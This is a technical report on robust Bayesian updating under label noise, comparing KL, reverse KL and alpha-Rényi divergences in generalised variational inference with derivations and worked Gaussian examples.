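# Robust Bayesian updating under label noise: what the choice of divergence (KL, reverse KL, alpha-Rényi) does

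## Wrong labels, Bayesian updating as optimisation, and three places for a divergence

Robust Bayesian updating is a way of learning from data when the model is wrong in some respect. One way it can be wrong is label noise, where people or programs have mislabelled some of the examples a classifier learns from, such as by marking a scan as showing a tumour when it does not. The ordinary Bayesian update counts every label as evidence, including the false ones, so the classifier can become confident but mistaken.

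One family of remedies rewrites the update as an optimisation problem and then changes parts of the problem. One part is a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Alternatives include reverse KL, which swaps the two arguments, and the alpha-Rényi family, in which a number α selects the divergence. How much changing the divergence helps against false labels depends on which of three places it occupies in the problem.

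### How labels go wrong

An input x has a true class y and a recorded label ỹ, and there are K classes. In symmetric label noise, the simplest kind, the label moves to another class with a fixed probability ρ, and all K−1 wrong classes are equally likely. With ten classes and ρ = 0.2, a picture of a dog keeps its label 80% of the time and is labelled "truck" about 2.2% of the time, as often as "cat".

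Annotators confuse dogs with cats far more often than with trucks. A class-dependent noise model represents this with a table of probabilities T, where Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an example of class i gets label j. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives crowdsourced image labelling as the typical case. For input-dependent noise, where the chance of an error also depends on the individual example, its typical case is medical image diagnosis. For two classes, the paper requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 at every input. If 60% of dogs were labelled "cat" and 40% of cats were labelled "dog", then 60% of dogs and 60% of cats would be labelled "cat", so the label would carry no information about the animal.

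In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) describe input-dependent noise as the most realistic of these models, because hard or ambiguous examples are mislabelled more often than easy ones. They built test sets by degrading clean inputs and having a pool of classifiers label the degraded versions. As the contrast falls in a photograph of a dog, for instance, the fur and snout disappear until the silhouette looks like a black cat. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these sets in ways that did not appear when a similar amount of noise came from unreliable annotators. It is therefore hard to judge how difficult a dataset is from a noise rate alone, such as "40% noise".

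Theorems about robustness usually start from a more abstract description that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Mildner, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Generalised Variational Inference*, state Huber contamination as

P₀ = (1−ε)P_θ + εG, with 0 < ε < ½.

Here P₀ is the process that produced the data, P_θ is a distribution the model can represent, and G is an arbitrary source of bad data that supplies a fraction ε of the total. Symmetric noise fits this form, with ε = ρ and G the distribution of examples with a wrong label. Input-dependent noise fits less well because, if the classes do not overlap and P_θ is the clean distribution, ε must be at least the highest error rate at any input. A dataset with 10% wrong labels overall but 60% on its blurriest pictures therefore falls outside the definition.

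### What one flipped label does

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior π(θ), a probability distribution over the model's parameters θ that expresses what the modeller knows before seeing the data. The likelihood p(y|x,θ) is the probability the model with parameters θ gives to label y at input x. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of every recorded label, then rescaling to a total of 1, gives the posterior p(θ|D), where D is the data. In a Bayesian neural network (BNN), θ is all the network's weights. Because −log p(y|x,θ) is the log loss, the posterior favours parameters with a low total log loss and a high prior probability.

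Logistic regression with a single input shows how a false label affects this calculation. The model is p(y=1|x,θ) = 1/(1+e^(−θx)). In this illustration, the true value is θ = 1 and the only alternative is θ = 0, which gives each class probability one half whatever the input. One example has x = 10 and true class 1.

- Recorded correctly, it has probability 0.99995 under θ = 1 and 0.5 under θ = 0. The odds in favour of the truth rise by a factor of just under 2.
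- Recorded as class 0, it has probability 0.000045 under θ = 1 and still 0.5 under θ = 0. The odds fall by a factor of about 11,000.

A correct label at x = 1 raises the odds by a factor of only 1.46, so it takes 25 of them to undo the one flip. A flip at x = 20 takes 51. The number needed grows without limit as x increases, because the log loss of the flipped example under θ is log(1+e^(θx)), which is approximately θx when θx is large.

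The influence function is the standard tool for measuring this kind of sensitivity. *New robust statistical procedures for polytomous logistic regression models* (2017) describes it as the first-order bias from an infinitesimal contamination at a given point. In logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, which minimises total log loss, an example's influence is proportional to (y − p)x, where p is the fitted probability of class 1. As x grows, this product vanishes if the label is correct, because y − p shrinks faster than x grows. If the label is flipped, y − p tends to −1 and the product grows without limit.

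The influence of a wrong label is unbounded only because inputs can be extreme. At any fixed x it is finite, since a label can only switch between 0 and 1. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) makes this point and concludes that the influence function alone cannot determine how mislabelling affects the estimate. Bounded inputs do not make log loss safe, however. *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model* (2024) calls maximum likelihood's lack of robustness to wrong labels well known despite the bound on influence, and *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) finds that the second-order influence function, which governs the fitted classifier's error rate, is unbounded. In a neural network, learned features take the place of x, and training can increase their scale.

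The underlying problem is likelihood misspecification, which means that no parameter value makes the model match the process that produced the data, including the label errors. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the recorded label at x = 10 is wrong with probability 0.1, but the model with θ = 1 gives a wrong label there a probability of only 0.00005. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, attribute the problem to the assumption that the likelihood is correct. Under that assumption, the observations that fit worst are the most informative, so they have a disproportionate effect on the result. Collecting more data of the same quality does not fix this.

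### Measuring accuracy and confidence

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, does not capture all the harm from wrong labels, because they can also make a classifier overconfident or underconfident. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the disagreement. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weights keep bins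 with few predictions from distorting the total.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel inside an ECE bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the computed ECE falls as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same. A small difference in ECE between two methods therefore means little when their test sets differ in size.

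Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the log loss on test data, summed or averaged over examples. It penalises both wrong predictions and misplaced confidence. The loss on an example is 0.69 if the model gave the true class a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 if it gave 0.001.

Both measures depend on whether the test labels are clean. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated but the test labels have 20% symmetric noise over ten classes, its predictions at 95% confidence match the recorded label only 76% of the time. At that confidence level, this adds a 19-point gap to the ECE that is entirely due to the test set. Conversely, a classifier that has learned the noisy frequencies exactly assigns 80% probability to classes that are certain, so it is underconfident when measured against clean labels. Overconfidence is more likely than underconfidence when the model is flexible enough to fit individual false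 labels.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

The KL divergence between a distribution q over the parameters and the prior π is the average of the log ratio of the two, for parameters drawn from q:

KL(q‖π) = E_q[log q(θ) − log π(θ)].

It is zero when q and π are equal and positive otherwise, and the order of the arguments matters. If q puts probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on two parameter values and π puts 0.5 on each, then KL(q‖π) is 0.37 and KL(π‖q) is 0.51. Here, KL(q‖·) is called plain KL and KL(·‖q) reverse KL. Much of the variational literature swaps these names, so checking the order of the arguments is safer than relying on the name.

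Bayes' rule looks like multiplication, but it is also the answer to a minimisation problem. Over all probability distributions q on the parameters, the exact posterior is the one that minimises

E_q[−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ)] + KL(q‖π).

The expected log loss pulls q towards parameters that fit the data, and the KL term penalises moving away from the prior. Knoblauch and colleagues trace the result to 1975 work by Imre Csiszár and by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, and say that Arnold Zellner rediscovered it in statistics in 1988.

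The proof takes three steps. Both terms are averages under q, so they combine into one:

E_q[log q(θ) − log(π(θ) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,θ))].

The product inside the second logarithm is the numerator of Bayes' rule. It does not add up to 1 over all θ; call its total Z. Dividing the product by Z turns it into the posterior p(θ|D), and compensating for the division leaves

KL(q‖p(θ|D)) − log Z.

Z does not depend on q, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero exactly when q = p(θ|D).

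In the two-parameter example, suppose θ = 0 and θ = 1 have equal prior probability and we observe one flipped label at x = 2, which has likelihood 0.5 under θ = 0 and 0.119 under θ = 1. The objective is 1.41 if q stays at the prior and 1.39 if q puts all its probability on θ = 0. The exact posterior puts 0.19 on θ = 1 and brings the objective down to 1.17, which equals −log Z. Without the KL term, the minimiser would put all its probability on the best-fitting value, θ = 0, because of one false label.

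Accepting the exact posterior means accepting this objective, including its log loss. If log loss scores parameters poorly on corrupted labels, computing the posterior more precisely does not help.

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for a neural network, so variational inference (VI) minimises the same objective over a restricted, tractable family Q of distributions. A common choice is the mean-field family, which treats all parameters as independent. Since the objective equals KL(q‖p(θ|D)) − log Z, VI also finds the member of Q with the smallest KL divergence to the exact posterior. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) gives both forms, which always yield the same q when the divergence is KL.

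### Generalised variational inference

If the posterior solves an optimisation problem, a modeller who dislikes the posterior can change the problem. That is the idea of generalised variational inference (GVI). Knoblauch and colleagues define a posterior by three choices, which they write as P(ℓ, D, Q):

q* = the member of Q that minimises E_q[Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)] + D(q‖π).

The loss ℓ, the divergence D and the family Q can all be chosen freely. (D denotes the divergence, except in p(θ|D), where it is the data.) Log loss, KL and the set of all distributions give the exact posterior, and restricting that set to a tractable family gives VI. The plus sign follows from the paper's assumptions about the objective. These are that it increases with the expected loss and with the deviation from the prior, that it combines the two by a fixed rule, and that it reproduces Bayes' rule when D is KL and Q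 contains all distributions.

Standard Bayesian inference rests on three assumptions, and each part of P(ℓ, D, Q) relaxes one of them.

Changing the loss relaxes the assumption that the likelihood is correct. A modeller who suspects wrong labels can replace log loss with a robust loss, which bounds the influence of any single wrong label.

The divergence relaxes the assumption that the prior is correct. A prior is misspecified when it does not express what the modeller knows. The standard example is the default prior for Bayesian neural networks, which gives every weight an independent standard normal distribution. This prior implies that the network has a single most likely setting and that its weights are unrelated, but researchers know that networks have many equally good settings and that the best weights in one layer depend on those in the previous layer.

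The family relaxes the assumption of unlimited computation.

Knoblauch and colleagues prove this division of labour as a theorem. With the data, prior and family held fixed, making the posterior robust to a wrong model requires changing the loss. Making it robust to a wrong prior, or changing how it expresses uncertainty, without altering which parameter counts as best, requires changing the divergence. Label errors are a fault of the likelihood, so on this account the loss is the part to change, and a new divergence from the prior can change the effect of label noise only indirectly, through the width and position of q. Whether this division holds in real networks is an empirical question, particularly because Q is usually crude. *Exact Solutions to Unrestricted Generalized Variational Inference Problems* (2026) notes that for divergences other than KL the posterior can often be found only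 by optimising over Q, so an experiment mixes the effect of the divergence with that of the family.

### Three places for a divergence

The divergence **between q and the prior** is the D(q‖π) of GVI. It controls how q may depart from the prior and sets the penalty for each departure.

**Between q and the target posterior.** Here the target is still the exact posterior p(θ|D), based on log loss, and the divergence measures how far q is from it. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) replaced the usual KL(q‖p(θ|D)) with a Rényi divergence between the same two distributions. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) is a recent application. The purpose is to improve the approximation, since mean-field VI tends to produce a q that is too narrow and another divergence can widen it. But even a perfect approximation would keep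 any effect the false labels had on the exact posterior.

In GVI, the data enter through the loss, and the divergence D compares q with the prior alone. GVI is often wrongly described as using D to compare the approximate posterior with the target posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues call methods that do this discrepancy variational inference, and state that in general no choice of loss, divergence and family in P(ℓ, D, Q) reproduces them. Later work keeps to this definition of GVI, including *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, and Song, Xiao and Yin (2026), in *Confronting Uncertainty in Mechanism-AI Coupled Dynamical Systems via Optimal Transport*. The bibliography of *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) also lists the two lines of research separately.

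The two positions are easy to confuse because they are equivalent for KL. The log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, up to a constant, so the KL divergence to the posterior separates into a data term and a prior term. For a Rényi divergence with α other than 1, the likelihood and the prior are both inside an average of powers and can't be separated this way. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025) object to discrepancy VI for this reason, describing it as "conflating model and prior misspecification" in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*. Knoblauch and colleagues go further and call it suboptimal, in a sense that depends on accepting the Bayesian objective as the right one.

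With log loss, the **data-fit term** already contains a divergence. Averaged over many examples, log loss equals KL(P₀‖P_θ) plus a constant that does not involve θ, so standard Bayesian inference implicitly looks for the parameters that minimise this KL, as *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) notes. P₀ and P_θ are distributions over data, whereas q and π are distributions over parameters. Replacing KL(P₀‖P_θ) with a more tolerant divergence gives a different loss. Several robust losses arise this way, and GVI accommodates them through ℓ.

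An α can enter the data fit by another route. For each example, Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, use the loss

−(1/α) log E_q[p(y|x,θ)^α], with 0 < α ≤ 1,

and keep KL(q‖π) as the prior term. As α → 0 this becomes the expected log loss of ordinary VI, which scores each parameter value separately. At α = 1 it is the log loss of the averaged prediction, so parameter values that are individually poor can still do well as a team. The objective is not a case of P(ℓ, D, Q), since for α > 0 the data term is no longer an average under q of a loss on θ.

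A recommended value such as α = 0.5 can be interpreted only with its formula, because papers define α differently. Ordinary VI corresponds to α → 1 for Li and Turner and to α → 0 for Cordero-Encinar and colleagues. Conventions differ even among divergences to the target posterior. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) puts the target first and scales the divergence so that α → 0 gives KL(q‖p(θ|D)), whereas the α → 0 limit in Li and Turner's version is not a KL divergence. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021) lists three further divergences with a parameter called α and warns of confusion.

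| Where the divergence enters | Error it addresses | What α denotes | Ordinary VI at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between q and the prior π (GVI) | Prior misspecification | Position in the alpha-Rényi family, from KL(π‖q) at α → 0 to KL(q‖π) at α → 1 | α → 1 |
| Between q and the target posterior p(θ\|D) (discrepancy VI) | Poor approximation by a restricted family | Order of the Rényi divergence to the target, in the convention of Li and Turner | α → 1 |
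| In the data-fit term | Likelihood misspecification, which includes wrong labels | Weight on the averaged prediction as against single parameter values, in the loss of Cordero-Encinar and colleagues | α → 0 |

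## The alpha-Rényi family: how one number runs from reverse KL to KL

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, concentrate on one replacement for KL(q‖π), the alpha-Rényi divergence:

D_AR(q‖π) = 1/(α(α−1)) · log ∫ q(θ)^α π(θ)^(1−α) dθ, for any α except 0 and 1.

For α between 0 and 1, the integral measures how much q and π overlap. It equals 1 when they are the same and falls to 0 when they have no parameter values in common. Its logarithm is therefore zero or negative, and the factor in front is negative, so the divergence is zero or positive.

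In the earlier example, q puts probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 on two parameter values, and π puts 0.5 on each. At α = 0.5 the integral becomes the sum √0.45 + √0.05 = 0.894. Its logarithm is −0.112 and the factor is −4, so D_AR is 0.446, which is between KL(q‖π) = 0.37 and KL(π‖q) = 0.51.

### The two limits

At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula gives 0/0, so we define its values there as limits. The derivation assumes that q and π are positive on the same parameter values and that both KL divergences are finite.

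**As α → 1**, write the integral as an average under q:

∫ q^α π^(1−α) dθ = E_q[(q/π)^(α−1)] ≈ 1 + (α−1) E_q[log(q/π)].

The approximation holds because a number raised to a tiny power t is about 1 plus t times its logarithm. The average on the right is KL(q‖π), so the logarithm of the integral is about (α−1) KL(q‖π). Dividing by α(α−1) gives KL(q‖π)/α, which tends to KL(q‖π) as α approaches 1.

**As α → 0**, write the same integral as an average under π:

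∫ q^α π^(1−α) dθ = E_π[(q/π)^α] ≈ 1 + α E_π[log(q/π)] = 1 − α KL(π‖q).

The logarithm is about −α KL(π‖q), and dividing by α(α−1) leaves KL(π‖q)/(1−α), which tends to KL(π‖q).

Swapping q and π in the definition has the same effect as replacing α with 1−α, so the divergence is symmetric at α = 0.5.

An identity that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove gives another view of the family. In the scaling used here, for 0 < α < 1, it reads

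α(1−α) D_AR(q‖π) = the minimum over r of [α KL(r‖q) + (1−α) KL(r‖π)].

The best compromise r between q and π is proportional to q^α π^(1−α). In the two-value example at α = 0.5, r has probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergences from q and π are 0.092 and 0.131, which average 0.112, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.446 again. When α is close to 1, divergence from q is weighted much more heavily than divergence from π, so r stays near q and nearly all of the weighted average is (1−α) KL(q‖π).

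The family connects the two KL divergences, but its values need not lie between theirs. If q is (0.9, 0.1) and π is (0.1, 0.9), both KL divergences are 1.76, while D_AR at α = 0.5 is 2.04.

### What each direction punishes

KL(q‖π) averages log(q/π) under q, so it heavily penalizes q for putting mass where π has little. Regions where π has mass but q has little hardly affect the average. KL(π‖q) averages log(π/q) under π instead, so it penalizes q for missing those regions.

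Suppose π is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.999, 0.001). Then KL(q‖π) is 0.69 and KL(π‖q) is 2.76. If q instead gives the second value zero probability, KL(q‖π) stays at 0.69 but KL(π‖q) becomes infinite. Swapping q and π swaps the two results.

An example in van Erven and Harremoës shows what α does in between. Let q be the prior restricted to some set A of parameter values and rescaled to a total of 1. In the scaling used here, the divergence is then

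D_AR(q‖π) = −log π(A) / α.

If q leaves out half of the prior's mass, the divergence is 0.77 at α = 0.9, 1.39 at α = 0.5 and 6.93 at α = 0.1. If the prior instead covers only half of q's mass, α in the formula becomes 1−α, so the divergence is 6.93 at α = 0.9 and 0.77 at α = 0.1. Lowering α from 1 towards 0 therefore increases the penalty for leaving out what the prior includes and reduces the penalty for including what the prior leaves out. For α strictly between 0 and 1, neither mismatch makes the divergence infinite as long as q and π overlap.

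Inside that range, changing α can change the divergence only by a limited factor. A bound from van Erven and Harremoës implies that the values at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 differ by at most a factor of three, whatever q and π are. This maximum factor grows without limit as either setting approaches 0 or 1.

### Two Gaussians

Variational methods for neural networks commonly use a Gaussian for each weight, both in the prior and in q. For q = N(m, s²) and π = N(μ₀, σ₀²), the divergence has a closed form:

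D_AR(q‖π) = (m−μ₀)²/(2σα²) + 1/(α(1−α)) · log(σα / (s^(1−α) σ₀^α)),

with σα² = (1−α)s² + ασ₀².

To derive it, note that q^α π^(1−α) is the exponential of a quadratic in θ. Completing the square and integrating gives

(s^(1−α) σ₀^α / σα) · exp(−α(1−α)(m−μ₀)²/(2σα²)),

and taking the logarithm and multiplying by 1/(α(α−1)) gives the closed form. It agrees with the formula in van Erven and Harremoës after division by α, since they use Rényi's original scaling.

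The first term charges for a shift in the mean and the second for a mismatch in spread. As α → 1, σα² becomes σ₀² and the shift term becomes (m−μ₀)²/(2σ₀²). In the spread term, the logarithm and α(1−α) both go to zero, and the ratio of their derivatives gives log(σ₀/s) + s²/(2σ₀²) − ½. The sum is the standard formula for KL(q‖π). As α → 0, σα² becomes s², and the same steps give

(m−μ₀)²/(2s²) + log(s/σ₀) + σ₀²/(2s²) − ½,

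which is KL(π‖q).

If s = σ₀, then σα equals both, the spread term is zero, and the divergence is (m−μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) for every α. For example, the divergence is 2 when m is two standard deviations from μ₀. So α matters only when s and σ₀ differ. In that case it also changes how much a shift in the mean adds to the divergence, because σα² moves from the variance of q to that of the prior as α goes from 0 to 1.

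The next table takes the prior N(0, 1) and puts the mean of q at 1.

| α | q half as wide as the prior (s = 0.5) | q twice as wide as the prior (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| → 0, which is KL(π‖q) | 2.81 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| → 1, which is KL(q‖π) | 0.82 | 1.31 |
| 1.25 | 0.70 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 0.49 | infinite |

For any one-dimensional Gaussian q and prior with different widths, the divergence falls as α rises if q is narrower than the prior, and increases with α if q is wider. A posterior is usually narrower than the prior once there is a fair amount of data, so lowering α usually raises the penalty.

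The size of the effect depends heavily on the mismatch between q and the prior. With equal means and a q 0.9 times as wide as the prior, the two KL limits, KL(π‖q) and KL(q‖π), are 0.012 and 0.010. With a q one tenth as wide, they are 47.2 and 1.81.

### Settings above 1

For α > 1 the exponent on π is negative, so π^(1−α) grows in the tails. The tails of q^α have to shrink faster than that, or the integral is infinite. For Gaussians the requirement is σα² > 0, which means

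s² < ασ₀²/(α−1).

*Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures* (2022) gives the same condition for a Gaussian with independent coordinates, where it must hold in every coordinate. The variance of q may be up to five times the prior's at α = 1.25 and up to twice the prior's at α = 2, and this limit falls toward the prior's variance as α grows. When q and the prior both treat the weights as independent, the divergence for the network is the sum of the divergences for each weight, so a single weight whose q is too wide makes the total infinite.

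When α > 1, D_AR can exceed KL(q‖π), as in the last column of the table, where D_AR is 3.66 and KL(q‖π) is 1.31. Knoblauch and colleagues state that it never does, because D_AR is smaller than Rényi's original divergence when α > 1. But van Erven and Harremoës prove that the original never decreases as α rises, so above α = 1 it is at least KL(q‖π). Since D_AR is the original divided by α, this shows only that D_AR is at least KL(q‖π)/α. The claim is right for Gaussians when q is narrower than the prior, which is the case Knoblauch and colleagues mostly have in mind.

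Knoblauch and colleagues show that the alpha-Rényi divergence also has a closed form when q and π belong to the same non-Gaussian exponential family, such as the gamma or beta family. This holds for every α between 0 and 1 and for some values outside that range.

When the divergence has no closed form, one can estimate the average E_q[(q/π)^(α−1)] from samples of q and take its logarithm. Taking the logarithm of an estimated average introduces bias, and with one sample this bias removes most of α's effect. The logarithm then cancels the power, so the estimate is log(q/π)/α, with expected value KL(q‖π)/α. Li and Turner found the same for the divergence to the target posterior in Rényi's scaling, where the one-sample estimate has expected value KL at every α. More samples reduce the bias.

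### One setting in six conventions

All the common definitions use the same integral. They differ in the factor in front, whether they take a logarithm, and which distribution gets the exponent α. The scaling used in generalized variational inference (GVI) also appears elsewhere, for instance in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020).

Constantino Tsallis's version drops the logarithm from Rényi's divergence, and three other versions also have no logarithm. The one in Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), which *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) uses, puts the exponent α on the distribution that q is compared with. In Shun-ichi Amari's original version, α runs from −1 to 1 between the two KL limits. The version in *Infinite-dimensional gradient-based descent for alpha-divergence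 minimisation* (Daudel, Douc and Portier, 2020) keeps q first, as in GVI.

The table translates α = 0.25 in the GVI scaling into each convention. The values are for the narrow q above, N(1, 0.5²), against the prior N(0, 1).

| Convention | Formula, for q and π | Same setting | Value | KL(q‖π) at | KL(π‖q) at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVI | log ∫q^α π^(1−α) / (α(α−1)) | 0.25 | 1.71 | α → 1 | α → 0 |
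| Rényi's own, used by Li and Turner | log ∫q^α π^(1−α) / (α−1) | 0.25 | 0.43 | α → 1 | never |
| Tsallis | (∫q^α π^(1−α) − 1) / (α−1) | 0.25 | 0.37 | α → 1 | never |
| Daudel and colleagues | (∫q^α π^(1−α) − 1) / (α(α−1)) | 0.25 | 1.46 | α → 1 | α → 0 |
| Minka | (1 − ∫π^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1−α)) | 0.75 | 1.46 | α → 0 | α → 1 |
| Amari's original | 4(1 − ∫q^((1+α)/2) π^((1−α)/2)) / (1−α²) | −0.5 | 1.46 | α → 1 | α → −1 |

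The limit as α → 0 depends on the factor in front of the divergence. Rényi's divergence is α times D_AR, so it tends to zero when D_AR tends to KL(π‖q). *A Geometric Variational Approach to Bayesian Inference* (2017) defines the divergence in Rényi's scaling and then gives its limit at 0 as a KL divergence, which is true only after dividing by α.

How much the choice of definition matters depends on where the divergence appears in the objective. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* observes that the various definitions lead to the same optimisation in variational inference. This is true when the whole objective is a divergence from q to the target posterior, because each formula is then an increasing function of the others once α is converted between definitions, so the same q minimises them all.

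In GVI, the scale of the divergence also matters because it sets the trade-off with the loss. At α = 0.25, Rényi's own scaling gives one quarter of D_AR, so taking α from one paper and the formula from another can make the prior term four times too weak. Swapping the arguments by mistake is easier to miss at α = 0.5, because it doesn't change the divergence there.

This report calls KL(q‖p), where p is the target posterior, the KL divergence and KL(p‖q) the reverse KL, as Regli and Silva (2018) do in *Alpha-Beta Divergence For Variational Inference*. Some works swap these names, including *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022), which calls KL(q‖p) "reverse KL" and treats it as the standard choice in variational inference. Minka's terms are less ambiguous. He calls KL(q‖p) "exclusive", because q avoids regions where p has little mass, and KL(p‖q) "inclusive", because q has to cover the regions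 where p has mass.

### With and without the logarithm

The version without the logarithm usually goes by the name α-divergence. With the same α and the same order of arguments, it is a function of D_AR:

D_A(q‖π) = (1 − e^(−α(1−α) D_AR(q‖π))) / (α(1−α)).

D_A and D_AR nearly agree when D_AR is small, and they have the same KL limits at α = 0 and α = 1. When α > 1, the exponent is positive, so D_A grows exponentially in D_AR. Leaving out the logarithm has a mathematical advantage in this range. Daudel and colleagues note that the α-divergence is convex for every α, whereas van Erven and Harremoës show that Rényi's divergence is not convex in its first argument when α > 1. When we minimize over the set of all distributions, convexity ensures that every local minimum is global.

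For α between 0 and 1, the α-divergence D_A can't exceed 1/(α(1−α)), because the integral can't fall below zero. This limit is 4 at α = 0.5 and 11.1 at α = 0.9. D_AR has no upper limit, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the overlap disappears.

With the prior N(0, 1), q = N(0, s²) and α = 0.5, D_AR is 7.8 and D_A is 3.4 at s = 0.01. At s = 0.0001, D_AR rises to 17.0 but D_A only to 3.9. D_A approaches its ceiling of 4 sooner in large models, because D_AR adds up over independent weights. A hundred weights that each contribute 0.1 to D_AR give a D_AR of 10 and a D_A of 3.67. With a thousand, D_A is 4 to four decimal places, and moving q further from the prior barely increases it.

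Knoblauch and colleagues warn against using the α-divergence with α between 0 and 1 as the prior term. In a linear regression with 25 observations, α = 0.5 gave a posterior they could not visually distinguish from a single point at the maximum-likelihood estimate.

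## Alpha between the posterior and the prior

The smallest change GVI allows is to keep the log loss and replace KL(q‖π) with D_AR(q‖π). Knoblauch and colleagues propose this for models with a poor prior and recommend α between 0 and 1. They say that lowering α reduces a bad prior's effect on the posterior. They argue that KL is an arithmetic mean of the information that distinguishes q from π, while Rényi's divergence is a geometric mean, which extreme values distort less. In a problem with a known answer, lowering α reduces the effect of some bad priors but not others.

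### A Gaussian mean under two wrong priors

Suppose 100 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 have an average of exactly 0, and the task is to estimate the distribution's mean θ. The prior is N(5, σ₀²), so its centre is far from the data. For q = N(m, s²), the expected log loss is (n/2)(m² + s²) plus a constant, where n = 100. Adding the closed form of D_AR and setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

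m = 5 / (1 + nσα²), with σα² = (1−α)s² + ασ₀².

Doing the same for s² gives

n − (1−α)n²m² = (σ₀² − s²) / (s²σα²).

At α = 1 the solution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For other values of α, the two equations must be solved numerically. The table includes a broad prior (variance 1) and a tight prior (variance 0.001).

| Prior | α | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
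| N(5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.034 | 0.18 |
| N(5, 1) | 1 (KL) | 0.050 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| N(5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.020 | 0.0038 | 0.061 |
| N(5, 0.001) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| N(5, 0.001) | 1 (KL) | 4.55 | 0.00091 | 0.030 |
| N(5, 0.001) | 2.5 | 4.00 | 0.0000017 | 0.0013 |

Under the broad prior, α = 0.5 moves the posterior mean almost twice as far towards the wrong value as KL does, which is the opposite of the rule's intended effect. The rule works under the tight prior, where KL leaves the mean at 4.55, about 150 posterior standard deviations from the average of the data, and α = 0.5 lowers it to 0.14.

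However, this protection makes the posterior much wider than the data justify. A hundred observations determine the mean to within about 0.1, but the posterior for α = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.82. The penalty for a shift in the mean is (m−5)²/(2σα²). For α below 1, σα² includes part of q's own variance, so widening q reduces the penalty for being far from the prior. Here σα² rises from 0.001, when q is as narrow as the prior, to 0.34.

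For α above 1, the sign changes and a narrower q receives a smaller penalty, so α = 2.5 gives the narrowest posterior in the table, centred on 4.00.

The extra width also shrinks slowly as observations accumulate. While q is much wider than the prior, its variance is approximately 5/√((1−α)n), so it falls as 1/√n rather than 1/n. With 10,000 observations and α = 0.5, the variance is still 0.069, nearly 700 times the 0.0001 that the data alone would give.

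### When a low α protects against the prior

Under the broad prior, every posterior in the table is much narrower than the prior. The term (1−α)s² is then negligible and σα² is approximately ασ₀². Substituting this into the closed form gives

D_AR(q‖π) ≈ (m−μ₀)²/(2ασ₀²) + (1/α) log(σ₀/s) + log α/(2α(1−α)).

When s is small, KL(q‖π) is approximately (m−μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) + log(σ₀/s) − ½. So D_AR is about KL(q‖π)/α plus a constant that does not depend on m or s. The constant is −0.39 at α = 0.5 and 0.08 at α = 2.5.

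Minimising the log loss plus KL/α is the same as minimising KL plus α times the log loss. For a narrow posterior, choosing α therefore has nearly the same effect as giving each observation a weight of α, as a power posterior does. At α = 0.5 the 100 observations count as 50, and at α = 2.5 they count as 250. Ordinary Bayesian updating with 50 and 250 observations gives means of 0.098 and 0.020, close to the exact values.

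The approximation is less reliable for the variance. At α = 2.5 it predicts 0.0040 and the exact value is 0.0038, but at α = 0.5 it predicts 0.020 and the exact value is 0.034, because the reward for widening q is still strong there. This reward becomes negligible only when n is much larger than |1−α|(m−μ₀)²/(α²σ₀⁴), which is about 50 at α = 0.5 and 6 at α = 2.5. With 10,000 observations, the variance at α = 0.5 is within about 1% of the predicted value, which is twice the KL variance.

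Knoblauch and colleagues also use KL/α for α above 1, as a lower bound on D_AR. For α between 0 and 1, the inequality reverses, so they compare D_AR with KL itself and treat the difference as a term that makes the posterior more cautious.

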